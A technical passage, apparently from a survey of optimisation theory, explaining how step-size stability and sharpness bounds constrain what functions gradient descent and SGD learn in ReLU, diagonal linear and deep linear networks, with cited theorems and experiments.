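The kernel matrix gives a short proof. The sharpness λmax/N is at least uᵀGu/N for every unit vector u. If all entries of u are equal, this is the mean of all the entries of G, which is the squared length of the average output gradient. The output bias v₀ has derivative 1 on every example and contributes 1. Suppose that a unit is active on a fraction p of the inputs, and that these have mean x̄ and lie on average at distance m from the knot. Then the unit contributes

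p²(w²m² + v²(1 + x̄²)) ≥ 2|vw| · p²m√(1 + x̄²).

Here |vw| is the slope change, and the remaining factor p²m√(1 + x̄²) is at least ω. So every parametrisation of f has sharpness at least 1 + 2∫|f″|ω, and a stable one has sharpness at most 2/η. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

The table shows what the theorem allows for inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1] and a function with a single knot.

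| Position of the knot | ω | Largest slope change, η = 0.1 | Largest slope change, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 68 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,000 | 2,900 |

The constraint is strong in the middle of the data and almost absent near the edge, where a unit can be active on very few examples. It does not restrict how the function extrapolates.

Mulayoff and colleagues trained such networks with GD from the same starting point at several step sizes. The final sharpness matched 2/η, and the functions became smoother as η grew, mostly in the middle of the data. For each final function, they also computed the flattest parametrisation, whose sharpness was close to the theoretical lower bound. At large step sizes, the sharpness of GD's own solution was also close to that bound. In another run, they tripled the step size when GD was near a minimum. The loss rose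 abruptly and GD then converged to a smoother fit, which is good evidence that the step size caused the smoothing.

Very smooth fits tend to have their knots exactly on training inputs, a case the theorem excludes. A second theorem covers this case but adds an error term that is small only if the number of surplus hidden units is small compared with N.

### The largest coefficient and the sum of the coefficients

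In a diagonal linear network, f = Σₖ aₖbₖxₖ, stability has different consequences for GD and SGD. The function depends only on the coefficients βₖ = aₖbₖ, and the kernel matrix is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ (aₖ² + bₖ²) xᵢₖxⱼₖ.

Suppose that the d input features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The trace of H is then close to the sum of all the aₖ² + bₖ², which is at least 2Σ|βₖ|. By the trace condition, a stable minimum of single-example SGD therefore satisfies, approximately,

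Σₖ |βₖ| ≤ 1/η.

The sharpness is at least about the largest aₖ² + bₖ², so for GD the same argument gives only maxₖ |βₖ| ≤ 1/η. With d = 1,000, the coefficient vectors (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, …, 1) both have a largest entry of 1, so this condition does not distinguish them, although their entries sum to 3 and 1,000.

Wu and Su proved that, for uniformly distributed inputs, the bound on the sum limits the test error of SGD's stable minima to order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors in N and d. A bound on the largest coefficient gives no comparable guarantee.

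Their proof that the sharpness is at most roughly the largest aₖ² + bₖ² requires N > d, and then usually only one β fits the data, so there is nothing to select. When N < d, GD's stability does limit the sum, because the trace is at most N times the sharpness, but the limit is N/η instead of 1/η.

The experiments cover the case N < d. Wu and Su used 300 examples, 1,000 features and the true coefficients (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), and started from large weights to exclude the effect of a small initialisation. Under SGD, the trace stayed close to 2/η and the test error fell considerably as η grew. Under GD, the sharpness, the trace and the test error barely changed with η. SGD, unlike GD, also ended with aₖ² ≈ bₖ² however unequal the two layers were at the start.

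A step size can also be too large for SGD to be stable at the true function. With unit-variance inputs, every parametrisation of the true coefficients has a trace of about 6 or more, so single-example SGD is not mean-square stable at any of them when η exceeds about 1/3.

Stability also does not determine which of the stable solutions GD finds. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) found in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* that small steps lead to a low parameter norm and large steps to a low sharpness. They proved that neither of these biases alone minimises the test error for a simple regression task with diagonal networks.

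Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, trace the effect of large steps to two sums over the run. Let zₖ be η times the derivative of the loss with respect to βₖ. As on the hyperbola, each GD step multiplies the imbalance aₖ² − bₖ² by 1 − zₖ². The first sum, the Gain, adds up −log|1 − zₖ²|. The final solution minimises a penalty in which coefficients with a larger Gain are penalised more heavily. The coefficients that should be nonzero often have the largest gradients, so the Gain can lead to a denser solution. The second sum, the Drift, adds up terms of about 2zₖ³/3, which have the sign of zₖ and favour one sign of βₖ. It builds up early, while the gradients keep their sign, and mostly cancels once their signs alternate at the edge of stability. Depending on its direction, the Drift can reinforce or outweigh the Gain, so large steps can produce either denser or sparser solutions.

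### Many input dimensions

With d inputs, a ReLU unit switches on across a hyperplane instead of at a point. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the weighted bound to this case, including networks that do not fit the data exactly. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball, a unit whose hyperplane lies at distance t from the centre can be active on a fraction of the data proportional to (1 − t)^((d+1)/2). The weight contains the square of this fraction and the mean distance to the hyperplane, so it is proportional to

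(1 − t)^(d+2).

In ten dimensions, moving the hyperplane from t = 0.5 to t = 0.75 reduces the weight by a factor of about 4,000. The number of separate regions near the surface of the ball also grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore fit noise while keeping its sharpness low by using many units that each have large weights but are active on only a few examples.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues proved that the gap between training and test error still tends to zero for all sufficiently flat networks, at least as fast as N^(−1/(2d+2)) but, in the worst case, no faster than N^(−2/(d+1)). At the faster rate, cutting the gap tenfold in ten dimensions takes about 300,000 times as much data. For networks with small weights, the gap shrinks like N^(−1/4) in any dimension, so a tenfold cut takes 10,000 times as much.

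GD does find such solutions. In one experiment, GD trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples of a linear function in ten dimensions, with noise of variance 1 added to the targets. At η = 0.9, most units were active on at most 10% of the examples, and the mean squared distance from the noise-free function was 1.105, so the network had fitted the noise. With η = 0.01 and a penalty on the weights, this distance was 0.055.

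*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) showed that inputs on the surface of a sphere are even worse. A hyperplane can separate any one point of a sphere from all the other training inputs, so each example can have a hidden unit that is active on that example alone. For labels of +1 and −1, some choice of weights makes every diagonal entry of G equal to 4 and every other entry equal to 1. The sharpness is then 1 + 3/N, so GD is stable at this solution for step sizes up to almost 2, even if the labels are random. All the gradients have the same length, so single-example SGD is also stable there, up to η = ½.

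This seems to contradict Wu and Su, who proved that for inputs on a sphere the test error of stable minima is of order 1/(η²N) for SGD and d/(η²N) for GD, up to logarithmic factors. But their hidden units have no biases, so every unit's hyperplane passes through the centre and cuts the sphere in half, and no unit can isolate one example among many. Their bounds do not fully explain SGD's advantage, because SGD still had the lower test error when GD's step size was √d times larger than SGD's, which makes the two bounds equal.

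Real inputs usually have more structure than a ball or a sphere. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved that if the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space, the gap shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, so the exponent depends on m and not on d. In 50 dimensions with noise of variance 1, a network trained on inputs from a sphere ended at a mean squared distance of 1.02 from the noise-free function, compared with 0.07 for one trained on inputs from 20 lines. GD took far longer to overfit with 30,000 MNIST images as inputs than with Gaussian inputs.

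*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly even when the loss is smooth and convex, so this problem is not limited to neural networks.

### Logistic loss

With the logistic loss, stability does not exclude overfitting even for one input. Qiao and Wang take N equally spaced inputs with arbitrary labels and construct a network with output γ or −γ on each, according to its label. The sharpness of this network is at most a constant times

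(N²γ + 1)e^(−γ),

which tends to zero as γ grows. For N = 400 and γ = 30, the expression is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The cause is the vanishing curvature already seen with cross-entropy, so flatness does not restrict f where the network is very confident.

Flatness still constrains the function where the network is uncertain. Qiao and Wang obtained a weighted bound on f″, like the one for the squared loss, between the leftmost and rightmost training inputs with |f(x)| ≤ γ. If the network also generalises in the weak sense that its test loss approaches the best possible value as N grows, however slowly, the bound implies a rate of N^(−2/5) inside the uncertain region, which is optimal for functions of this smoothness. In their experiments, GD with a constant step size did not converge to the flat overfitting solutions, especially when N was large.

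### Noisy labels can favour sharper minima

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied deep linear networks with several outputs and noisy labels that the network cannot fit exactly. For small η, SGD approximately minimises

L + (η/4) E‖∇L_B‖²,

where L_B is the loss on a random batch. Among the minima of L, it therefore prefers those with the smallest batch gradients. The size of the batch gradients depends on the covariance of the label noise, and the trace of the Hessian does not.

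Suppose a two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs is trained to learn the identity map, and the inputs have covariance I. If the label noise has standard deviation 1 on both outputs, SGD selects the flattest minimum, which has trace 8. If the standard deviations are 1 and 10, it selects a minimum with trace 18.7. The gap between the selected minimum's trace and the flattest minimum's trace grows without limit as the noise becomes more uneven. Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions under uneven noise in multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched from SGD to GD in a linear network, the sharpening stopped.

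The effect is compatible with the stability conditions, which set only an upper limit on curvature. It also disappears at an interpolating minimum, where every batch gradient is zero, and in networks with a single output. In the linear model, all the minima compute the same function on the training data, so the extra sharpness does not mean worse predictions.

### When the kernel does not change

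In the kernel regime, GD ends at the exact solution nearest to its starting point θ₀ at any stable step size, so one can write down the function it learns. Let k(x) be the vector of inner products between the output gradient at a new input x and the N training gradients, all taken at θ₀. The learned function is

f(x) = f(θ₀, x) − k(x)ᵀG⁻¹r₀.

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) describes the corresponding bias as minimising a norm defined by the kernel. Stability can select between functions only if the kernel differs between minima.

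Diagonal linear networks show the transition without any change in width. Start with aₖ = √2·α and bₖ = 0 for every k. Under gradient flow, aₖ² − bₖ² stays constant, so the factor that multiplies feature k in the kernel is

aₖ² + bₖ² = 2√(α⁴ + βₖ²).

With α = 10, this factor rises from 200 to only 200.01 as βₖ grows from 0 to 1, so all exact solutions with coefficients of this size have almost the same sharpness. Training leads to the one with the smallest sum of squares. With α = 0.1, the factor rises from 0.02 to 2.0. Training then favours solutions with a small sum of absolute values, and solutions with different coefficients can have very different stability limits.
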